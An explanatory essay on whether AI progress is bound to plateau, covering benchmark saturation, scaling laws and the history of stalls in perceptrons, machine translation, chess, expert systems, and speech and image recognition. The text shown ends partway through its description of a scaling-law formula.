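# Is AI progress bound to plateau? The evidence from AI's history and the no-free-lunch theorems

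## What would it mean for AI progress to plateau?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that ordinarily takes human intelligence, such as writing, proving theorems or recognising faces. AI systems have improved quickly since the early 2010s, and people disagree about whether this improvement has to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, says that up to 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically.

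In this debate, a plateau is a period in which some measure of ability stops rising, temporarily or permanently. A ceiling is a level that no later system can pass. The two are easy to confuse because both look like a flat line on a chart.

### The basic terms

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label. Most current models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple connected units. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures the error in the output, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A language model learns from text, mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first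 train it on a vast amount of text, which is called pre-training, and then refine it with selected examples and rewards for good answers, which is called post-training.

Loss is the average error of a model's predictions, so lower is better. If a language model gives probability p to the actual next word, its loss on that word is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is one half and 2.30 when p is one tenth. Loss measures how well the model predicts text, and researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what it can do.

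Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025, according to figures from Bengio and colleagues. Scaling means making a model larger, or giving it more data or computation, without changing its basic design. So far, a tenfold increase in training compute has tended to bring a predictable gain in performance. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law.

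### Four claims behind one word

The weakest claim is that scores on a particular test have stopped rising. As systems improve, their scores bunch up near full marks, which is called benchmark saturation. Leading models already score over 90% on MMLU, a widely used collection of undergraduate-level exam questions, so further progress can add less than ten points. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, the older ones more often.

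Their measure divides the gap between the best model and the fifth best by the statistical uncertainty in that gap, then turns the ratio R into an index, exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the two models score 92% and 90%. The formula treats the 10,000 questions as if they were only 100, so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. The uncertainty is then about 4 points, R is about 0.49 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the models instead score 31% and 29%, the index is even higher, at 0.91, although they fail most of the test. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when models' scores cluster well below the maximum, and they concede that this is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. Their "nearly half" may therefore include some tests on which models could still improve.

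Another claim is that one method has stopped producing gains. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, said that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The think tank CFG, in *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, warned against reading this as a hard ceiling on AI progress, because pre-training is only one part of AI. Consistent with that warning, Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, while larger pre-training runs have also continued to help. Even *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which argues that a plateau may be near, attributes the recent gains to a new technique, step-by-step reasoning, that took over after base models had levelled off.

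The whole field could also stall. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up four scenarios for 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce. In the most pessimistic, capabilities stay roughly where they were in 2025 because existing approaches reach their limits and money, computing power or new ideas fail to make up the difference. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The comparison is useful partly because faster flight was physically possible. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound for decades, but airlines did not find it worth copying. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the safety report, described a similar risk for AI in an interview that Landymore recounts in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden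 Wall*. He said AI could meet an unforeseen difficulty to which "we don't find any solution quickly", though he called a stall a minority scenario. The British government's planning exercise *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five futures, and even in the slowest, progress slows but does not stop.

The strongest claim is that no future system can pass a certain level, whatever method its builders use and however long they keep trying. Only this claim implies that progress is bound to stop. The weaker claims do not establish it without further premises. When one method stalls, the whole field has stalled only if no other method is ready to take over. To conclude that the field has reached a ceiling, one must also show that no other method ever will be, and a chart of past results cannot show that by itself.

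### Slowing down without a ceiling

Here are two invented rules for turning an input x, such as computation, into a score. One is the base-10 logarithm of x, and the other is 100(1 − 1/√x).

| Input x | log₁₀ x | 100(1 − 1/√x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 99.9 |
| 100,000,000 | 8 | 99.99 |

Under both rules, each extra unit of x raises the score by less than the one before. The logarithm still passes any given number eventually, although a score of 20 takes an input of 10²⁰, which may be prohibitively expensive, whereas the other score never passes 100. Diminishing returns are therefore evidence that progress per unit of input is slowing, but they don't show whether there is a ceiling.

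Diminishing returns to compute may not show up as a slowdown over time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If ability rose with the logarithm of compute, gaining one point for each tenfold increase, it would rise by about 0.7 points every year. If spending then stopped growing, and compute with it, ability would plateau even though the logarithm has no upper limit.

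The shape of the curve also affects whether poorer developers can catch up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns to computation will let developers with small budgets approach the performance of the richest. Suppose a rich developer always has 100 times the computation of a poor one. On the logarithm, the rich developer stays 2 points ahead forever. On the capped curve, the lead shrinks from 9 points to 0.9 and then to 0.09 as both developers' computation grows. The catch-up that the paper predicts therefore requires something like the capped curve. The paper derives this catch-up for next-token prediction on a fixed kind of text, and argues separately that this measure tracks abilities people care about.

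But the capped column has a ceiling only because it measures the score as a percentage. Its share of errors falls from 10% to 1%, then to 0.1% and 0.01%. If we count the nines in the score instead, the same systems giving the same answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is exactly half the logarithm and has no upper limit. The choice of scale matters in practice. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps in a row, an error at any step ruins it, and the errors are independent. Raising the share of steps a system gets right from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point, but it raises the share of jobs finished from about one in 23,000 to about nine in ten.

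### A level of what?

The example so far has involved only one task. Real systems face many, and their abilities are what researchers call jagged. *Отчет Стэнфорда* ("Stanford's report"), on the news site 24tv.ua, summarises findings from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI that models of early 2026 could reach gold-medal standard at mathematical olympiads but read an analogue clock correctly only about half the time.

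A more recent case comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In November 2026 it published an updated version with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an account in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse at work requiring judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

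Even a single kind of measure can give very different results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is Naam's own and relies on a reconstruction of METR's scale from other test scores.

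In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think the problem is more basic than measurement. An exponential curve of intelligence needs a vertical axis, and they doubt that there is one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a broad range of goals and environments. But there are vastly many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort and weight them. For any formula that rates a system at 3.56, there is another, about as plausible, that gives a very different number. Human abilities can't serve as the yardstick either, because humans are peculiar too. They learn languages easily but can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", superhuman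 at some things and inept at others. On this view, neither a bizarre mistake nor a brilliant score on one kind of test is enough to show whether a system has great general ability.

The same results can show either progress or a plateau, depending on how the scores are combined. Suppose three successive systems score 60, 80 and 95 at mathematics, and all three score 50 at reading clocks. Their averages rise steadily, from 55 to 65 to 72.5. But someone who thinks a general intelligence must at least manage the basics might rate each system by its worst score. By that measure all three systems score 50, and there has been no progress.

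Single scores may be less arbitrary in practice than the argument suggests. Researchers have used factor analysis and related methods to estimate how much one hidden quantity could explain the pattern of scores across many tests. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation among frontier models, and in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one ability number, which predicts its benchmark scores well, with exceptions such as models that are strong at coding and poor at vision.

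Some of this agreement may come from the choice of tests. The 156-model study takes its result as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers far fewer models, most pairs of tests correlate strongly, but scores on a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Newer and larger models also tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, which alone would produce a strong common factor. A single score is therefore a fair summary of the tests that went into it, but no guide to work outside them, such as designing a useful evaluation.

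Anyone who claims that AI has a ceiling therefore needs to say what scale they are using and how high the ceiling is on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that no finite entity could achieve all possible goals in all possible environments, so every system has some limits, as every person does. People want to know whether there is a limit on the abilities they care about, and whether it is close to the level of today's systems.

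### The arguments in brief

People who expect a plateau note that earlier approaches to AI raised great hopes and then stalled. They also argue that scaling is running out of data, electricity or money. The latest report of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, which Constantin (2026) covers in *Stanford AI100 report*, likewise describes scaling as hitting its limits. Another argument is that models cannot far surpass the people whose writing they learn from. The most ambitious argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. Those who disagree reply that larger systems with more computation have kept gaining ability, and that past forecasts of a halt were wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) takes a moderate version of this view, arguing that capability has improved predictably with computation and data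 for six years and that progress has so far overtaken each predicted plateau, including the diminishing returns that critics announced in 2022. It accepts that a plateau could still come.

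## Did earlier AI methods stall, and what ended each stall?

Both sides of this debate appeal to AI's past. Several methods that once seemed likely to lead to machine intelligence stopped improving and lost their funding, and experts said confidently that they had reached a limit. Progress on most of the problems these methods addressed later resumed and went well past that limit. How strongly this history counts as evidence against a lasting plateau depends on what the limits were, how good the evidence for them was, and what ended each stall.

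### The early forecasts

Earlier promises made the stalls look worse. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked these forecasts two years before they fell due, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

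He found little progress. The chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. A geometry program had won praise for a supposedly new proof about isosceles triangles that actually dated back to Pappus, around AD 300. The program's designer had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. IBM's Deep Blue eventually beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's talk.

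Forecasts of human-level machines did no better. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) cites a prediction by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. He also quotes a 1970 *Life* magazine article in which several computer scientists, whom he doesn't name, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to fifteen years. The fifteen years ended in 1985 without such a machine.

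### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, one of the earliest kinds of neural network, in the late 1950s. It runs a set of simple yes-or-no tests on its input, multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. Learning adjusts only the weights and the threshold. If the tests read two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, the perceptron answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, where θ is the threshold.

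Exclusive-or is the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, the weights would have to meet four conditions at once:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. So no choice of weights will work, however long the machine trains.

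A second layer solves the problem. One unit fires when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is on, and another fires when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. An output unit that subtracts the second result from the first and fires when the difference exceeds 0.5 computes exclusive-or.

Lehigh University's library note, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, lists exclusive-or among the main flaws that Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert found in Rosenblatt's design. But much of their book, *Perceptrons* (1969), is about pictures. They proved, for example, that if each of a perceptron's tests covers only a small patch of a picture, the perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece.

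Their proof uses a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces. No test covers both ends, so changing the left end adds a fixed amount a to the weighted sum, and changing the right end adds a fixed amount b, whatever the state of the other end. The sum starts at or below the threshold, and each change alone must raise it above the threshold for the machine to classify the joined figure correctly, so a and b are both positive. Making both changes therefore raises the sum even higher, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as one piece. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with changes to the picture in place of inputs. Minsky and Papert extended the theorem to perceptrons whose tests can each use points from anywhere in the picture, but only a limited number of them.

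Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgment", which they had not proved, was that adding layers to the perceptron would be "sterile". In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, they credit the single-layer perceptron with an "intriguing learning theorem", a proof that a simple training procedure will find suitable weights whenever such weights exist. They saw no reason to expect this advantage to carry over to machines with many layers. But they thought the question deserved serious research, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem for the layered case.

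Papert (1988) later wrote that many readers thought the book had proved that the whole neural-network approach was a dead end, when it had shown much less. He conceded that the book was partly to blame, because it identified real limits of one-layer networks but also made misleading suggestions that went beyond them.

The obstacle was training, because examples show what the final output should be but not what the units in the middle should do. The all-or-nothing threshold makes this harder, since a slight change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, then traces the error backwards through the layers to work out how changing each weight would affect it, all in one pass. For example, raising a weight by 0.1 might raise a middle unit's output by 0.01, which in turn lowers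 the final error by about 0.02.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, seventeen years after *Perceptrons*. Paul Werbos had described how to apply it to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, so part of the delay came from neglect. Backpropagation can settle on poor weights, so it never provided the guarantee that Minsky and Papert had asked about, but it worked well enough to be useful. Their theorems still hold, but they don't apply to networks that learn their own middle layers.

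### Machine translation

Research on computer translation began with a quick success. By 1954 Anthony Oettinger at Harvard had built a mechanical dictionary that converted Russian words into English one by one. According to Dreyfus, five American government agencies spent about $20 million on the research over the next decade. Linguists learned a great deal about the complexity of grammar and meaning, but the research did not produce good translations.

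Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation himself, explained both the early optimism and its collapse. Researchers had solved many problems in the first year or so, and concluded that a working system was just around the corner. But they had solved the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. His best-known example is "The box was in the pen". In a story about a child looking for a toy box, a reader knows the pen is a playpen because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect a machine to hold all the everyday knowledge that such choices require, so he considered fully automatic, high-quality translation impossible.

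In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, found no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" (*Language and Machines*, 1966). Hutchins (1996) remarks that people often forget or misunderstand what the report said. Its wording was more careful than its reputation suggests. It accepted that machine-aided translation of scientific text already existed, and it did not rule out useful machine translation in the longer term.

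The translation company Pangeanic says the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. But Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the report appeared, noted that sponsors had already been losing faith and cutting budgets for four or five years. This stall is hard to interpret because poor results drove the money away, and the lack of money then made better results less likely. The work also never stopped completely. The US Air Force used Systran, a rule-based system, to translate Russian texts from 1970.

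Statistical translation ended the stall. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM largely gave up writing rules of grammar. Instead, they had a computer compare the English and French versions of sentences from the Canadian parliament's proceedings and estimate how likely each word was to translate each word in the other language. Statistical systems led the field by the 2000s, and neural networks trained on even more text overtook them around 2016. Neither approach required people to write down facts about the world, such as that a box does not fit inside a writing pen.

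### Two critics and the case of chess

Dreyfus believed that the setbacks had a common cause. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he saw the same pattern of early success on easy tasks followed by diminishing returns and disappointment. He thought AI was like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon, rather than an object nearing the speed of light, which needs more energy for each further gain in speed. Paul Armer, a computer scientist at RAND, had argued that even if machine intelligence had an upper bound, nothing suggested that existing machines were close to it, but Dreyfus replied that "the boundary is near".

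Chess was one of Dreyfus's main examples. He argued that a strong player starts working through moves one at a time only after noticing, for example, that a rook is undefended or that one side of the board looks weak. The whole position shapes what stands out to the player. A digital computer can only work through moves, and their number grows exponentially. Programmers can add rules of thumb that discard unpromising lines, but these will sometimes discard the winning one. Dreyfus concluded that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He admitted that for chess this was only a practical difficulty, since a computer could in principle work out the entire game.

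By the time Hubert Dreyfus published his 1972 book, MIT's chess program MacHack had beaten him. In the book, he called himself a rank amateur and pointed to MacHack's tournament record instead. He wrote that the program had lost all its tournament games in the previous two years and seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as he would expect from the limits of digital computers.

James Lighthill, a British critic of AI who studied fluid mechanics, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. The Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's university research, asked him to survey the field and published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and cited many authors but no specific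 papers.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. General problem-solving methods work on small examples, but as problems get larger, the number of combinations to examine soon exceeds what any computer can handle. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he concluded that programs needed detailed knowledge of each particular problem, and that chess programs were no better than human amateurs. He expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, computer models of the brain would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work in between, such as general-purpose robots. The British government sharply cut its support for AI after the report.

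The explosion is real in chess, where a player typically has about 35 legal moves. Looking two moves ahead for each side means about 1.5 million sequences (35⁴), and looking five moves ahead means nearly 3,000 trillion (35¹⁰). A computer a thousand times faster can look less than two single moves further ahead. But programmers had already found a way to skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, and at its best this doubles the depth a program can reach with the same work. Each extra move of depth also made programs noticeably stronger, and exponential growth in computer speed gave a steady gain in depth. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second when it beat Kasparov, 24 years after Lighthill's report.

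Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but he wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play the same way to play well. In his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert had accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed.

On other questions Dreyfus was closer to the truth than the optimists were. He sorted intelligent activities into four types and thought that no program could handle the least formal type, which included translating a natural language and recognising varied or distorted patterns. He wrote that people learn these activities from clear examples, not from rules. Digital computers, which he had ruled out for these activities, later succeeded at them by learning from examples too. But in 1972 he left open whether a computer could start like a child and learn its way to intelligence,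 and said that he had argued only against programming a fully formed adult mind.

Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. Alchemists could not turn lead into gold, he wrote, but people eventually did, after they gave up alchemy and came to understand the atomic nucleus. By his own account, then, the goal was reachable with a different method. His argument was much stronger against the programs of 1965 than against every program that could ever run on a digital computer.

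### Expert systems

While neural networks were out of favour, most of the attention and money went to programs that manipulated symbols by rules. Papert says that, of these programs, expert systems did best in fame and fortune. An expert system stores the knowledge of human specialists as hundreds or thousands of if–then rules. One rule in MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on blood infections, was that if the bacterium takes a certain stain, is round and grows in clumps, there is suggestive evidence that it is staphylococcus. In the early 1980s the computer manufacturer DEC used an expert system to work out which components each customer's order required, and companies in many industries followed its lead.

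The difficulty was entering the knowledge and keeping it correct. Specialists could not state everything they knew, each new rule could interfere with old ones, and a system might give a foolish answer without warning when its rules did not cover a case. Dreyfus had described the underlying problem in 1972, using an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A jockey may be a bad bet today because his mother died yesterday. Someone could store the fact that people often do less than their best after a relative's death, but nobody would think to label it as relevant to horse racing. The fact is also relevant to countless other things, which no one could list in advance.

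The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, and interest in expert systems faded over the next few years. They never recovered as a leading approach to AI, although rule-based programs still do useful work in narrow areas such as calculating tax. Other methods took over much of the work people had hoped expert systems would do, and from the 1990s researchers increasingly turned to methods that estimate patterns from data.

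### Speech and images

Unlike the older cases, speech recognition has a series of scores on one kind of material. Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Researchers grade a system by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. The error rate of IBM's system fell from about 43% in 1995 to about 15% in 2004. Progress then slowed sharply. The leading systems all modelled speech as a chain of hidden states with hand-chosen statistical descriptions of the sounds, and years of refinement brought only small gains.

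In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft replaced the sound model with a deep neural network (one with many layers). The error rate on a standard set of Switchboard calls fell by about a third, from 23.6% to 16.1%. That was still slightly above IBM's figure from 2004, although people often describe the result as breaking through a barrier. The bigger advance was that the new method needed much less data. It learned from 309 hours of recorded speech, while the older method scored 17.1% on the same calls after training on about 2,000 hours. The new method also had room to improve, and by 2017 Microsoft had reached 5.1%, roughly the error rate of professional transcribers.

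Image classification improved more suddenly. In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs labeled photographs of objects from 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as an error if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winning entries had error rates of about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a deep network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto had an error rate of about 15%, while the best entry from any other team was still at 26%. The winning error rate fell below 4% by 2015 and close to 2% by 2017. For comparison, one researcher who tested himself on the images had an error rate of about 5%.

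Two contests are too few to show that the older methods had stalled. PASCAL VOC, a test in which programs locate objects in photographs, provides better evidence. Ross Girshick and colleagues, whose deep network greatly improved on the best previous result in 2013, wrote that performance on it had plateaued for several years.

In both fields, engineers had been choosing by hand which features of a sound or an image a program should use. Dreyfus quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who had identified this as the central obstacle half a century earlier. No program of their day could generate its own features, and they could "barely guess how this restriction might be overcome". Deep networks overcame it by learning their features from data, using backpropagation, which had been available since the 1980s. The change by 2012 was mostly in scale. The ImageNet network learned from 1.2 million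 labelled photographs and ran on graphics processors, chips designed for video games that can do many calculations at once.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Alleged limit | Evidence at the time | Length of the stall | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | One layer cannot compute exclusive-or or detect connected figures | Proof for one layer, opinion for more | About 17 years | Backpropagation through several layers |
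| Machine translation | No predictable prospect of useful results | Poor output after about $20 million of research | About 20 years | Statistics from paired texts, later neural networks |
| Chess | Exponential search keeps programs at amateur level | Tournament losses, and an argument from how people play | Brief, though 25 years passed between Dreyfus's book and Deep Blue | Faster computers and deeper search |
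| Expert systems | Nobody can write down all the relevant rules | Costly upkeep and foolish errors on unusual cases | No revival since the late 1980s | Replacement by methods that learn from data |
| Speech recognition | Errors stuck near 15% | Several years of small gains | About 7 years | Deep networks |
| Image recognition | Hand-made features had stopped improving | Flat scores on one test, two contests on another | A few years | Deep networks, large labelled collections and graphics processors |

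### Does the field always recover?

AI's history is strong evidence that a method can stall for years without having reached a limit on what machines can do. Work on perceptrons and work on machine translation had each been stalled for well over a decade when new methods restarted progress. Even a mathematical proof of a limit turned out to apply to only one class of machine.

The six cases in the table don't show that AI always gets past its stalls, but Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that it will get past the next one. If r out of n past stalls ended in recovery, the chance of recovery from the next one is (r + 1)/(n + 2) under this rule. The rule assumes that every recovery rate was equally likely before we looked at any cases, and that past and future cases are of the same kind. The chance is 6/8, or 75%, if we count expert systems as the only failure,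 and 7/8, or about 88%, if we count them as a success because the field moved on without them.

But perceptrons, speech and images are hardly separate cases, because the same family of methods, neural networks trained by backpropagation, ended all three stalls. If we count them as one recovery and still count expert systems as a failure, three of four cases recovered, and the chance of recovery falls to 67%.

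The choice of cases matters just as much. We remember these stalls largely because they ended, and historians write less about dead ends. One dead end was the General Problem Solver, which Simon and Newell introduced in 1957 as a program that could tackle many kinds of problem. Dreyfus reports that Newell and a colleague announced in 1967 that it should be "laid to rest", partly because it exhausted the computer's memory on all but modest problems. Nobody revived it. By 2017, nobody had built the general household robot that researchers had been promising since the 1960s, either. If we add these two to the six cases in the table as further failures, the chance is 6/10. The estimates therefore run from 60% to 88%, depending only on how we sort the same history.

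The estimate also depends on when the stalls are counted. In 1980, neither perceptrons nor translation had clearly recovered, after 11 and 14 years. With no recoveries in two cases, the estimated chance of recovering from the next stall would have been 25%, and Dreyfus would have looked like the better forecaster. But that count would have wrongly treated unfinished stalls as permanent. Unfinished stalls also make it impossible to refute the claim that AI always recovers eventually, because its defenders can always ask for more time.

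Each time a method stalled, an alternative was already available or within reach. The methods that ended the stalls in speech and images were decades old and needed more data and faster computers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton takes this pattern as the main lesson of AI's history. The whole field never stopped at once. Expert systems grew while neural networks languished, and statistical methods grew while expert systems declined. A future stall would probably end in a similar way if researchers again had untried ideas and computers kept improving, though AI's past doesn't guarantee either condition.

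A stalled method that will probably recover may still take a long time to do so. Someone who bet in 1966 that machine translation would become useful within ten years would have lost, and so would someone who bet in 1969 that neural networks would revive within fifteen.

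## Why might adding computation keep raising capability?

Deep networks ended the stalls in speech and image recognition once there was enough data and computing power to train them. Some researchers conclude from such cases that ability grows with computation, so machines will keep improving for as long as people can give them more of it.

### Moravec's argument from hardware

In an early version of this argument, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argued that AI programs improve at about the same pace as the computers that run them. In computer vision, 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Speed also affected which kind of program worked best. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters at 10 MIPS, but above 100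 MIPS, programs that learned the shapes from examples did better.

Moravec then estimated how fast a machine would need to be to match a person. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions per second, or 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

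Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly right. A graphics card that sold for about $1,600 in 2022 could do around 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, close to his 100 trillion instructions, though the two units are not strictly comparable. But nobody has built the humanlike robots he thought such computers would make possible. Either his estimate was too low, perhaps because the rest of the brain is harder to imitate than the retina, or fast hardware is not enough.

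Moravec's account offers another explanation for the early stalls. From 1960 to 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank and more research groups shared the money. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent chess programmers their biggest machines, and chess programs improved fairly steadily throughout the period. This comparison supports his account, although chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, which make progress easier on any hardware.

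In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough. McCarthy believed the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Neither faster computers nor new theory alone explains every advance. Layered neural networks needed backpropagation before faster computers could help them much, and then about 25 years of faster computers before they could beat other methods at image recognition.

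In an exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computers were supposed to matter for AI progress. He wrote that if progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies have since done something like the first part by concentrating enormous computing power on a few models.

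### The bitter lesson

Moravec's argument leaves open which programs can make use of a faster computer. The best-known answer is in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a method in which machines learn by trial and error.

Sutton argues that researchers usually work as if the computing power available to them will stay the same, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but computation gets exponentially cheaper, and within a few years researchers have far more of it. Simple methods that can use the extra computation then overtake the hand-built ones, which have become too complicated to benefit from it. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers see methods built on their own understanding of a problem outperformed by brute calculation.

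Sutton thinks two kinds of method, search and learning, can use almost any amount of computation. Search uses it while the machine is choosing an answer, as Deep Blue did when it examined millions of chess positions for each move. Learning uses it beforehand. In the board game Go, programmers spent many years trying to avoid search by encoding human knowledge. The programs that eventually succeeded, about twenty years after Deep Blue, combined large-scale search with learning from games they played against themselves. Sutton describes similar histories in computer vision and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

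The blogger Scott Alexander extends the idea to animals in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Chimpanzees outperform cows at most mental tasks, and he attributes such differences largely to the number of neurons, the efficiency of the connections between brain regions and the time an animal has to learn. He thinks the language model GPT-4 outperforms GPT-2 for much the same reasons. But he acknowledges that some animals have specialized abilities, such as birds that navigate by instinct, and species have also diverged in other ways over millions of years. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the record of AI itself.

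That record is less one-sided than Sutton's essay suggests. He writes that built-in knowledge eventually "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", but general methods have also stalled, including the General Problem Solver and the statistical speech systems he counts among the winners. The winning methods also contain some human design. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image.

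Over decades of AI research, methods that can make use of more computation have usually outperformed methods that can't. This history doesn't show that today's leading method will keep improving, and the pattern depends on a growing supply of affordable computation.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws quantify the gains from adding computation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls as a power law when the model grows, which means that each tenfold increase in size divides the loss by the same number.

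Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, produced the version that most later work starts from. They trained more than 400 models, the largest over 200 times the size of the smallest, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss that the formula predicts at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, which are the model's adjustable weights.
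- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large it is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
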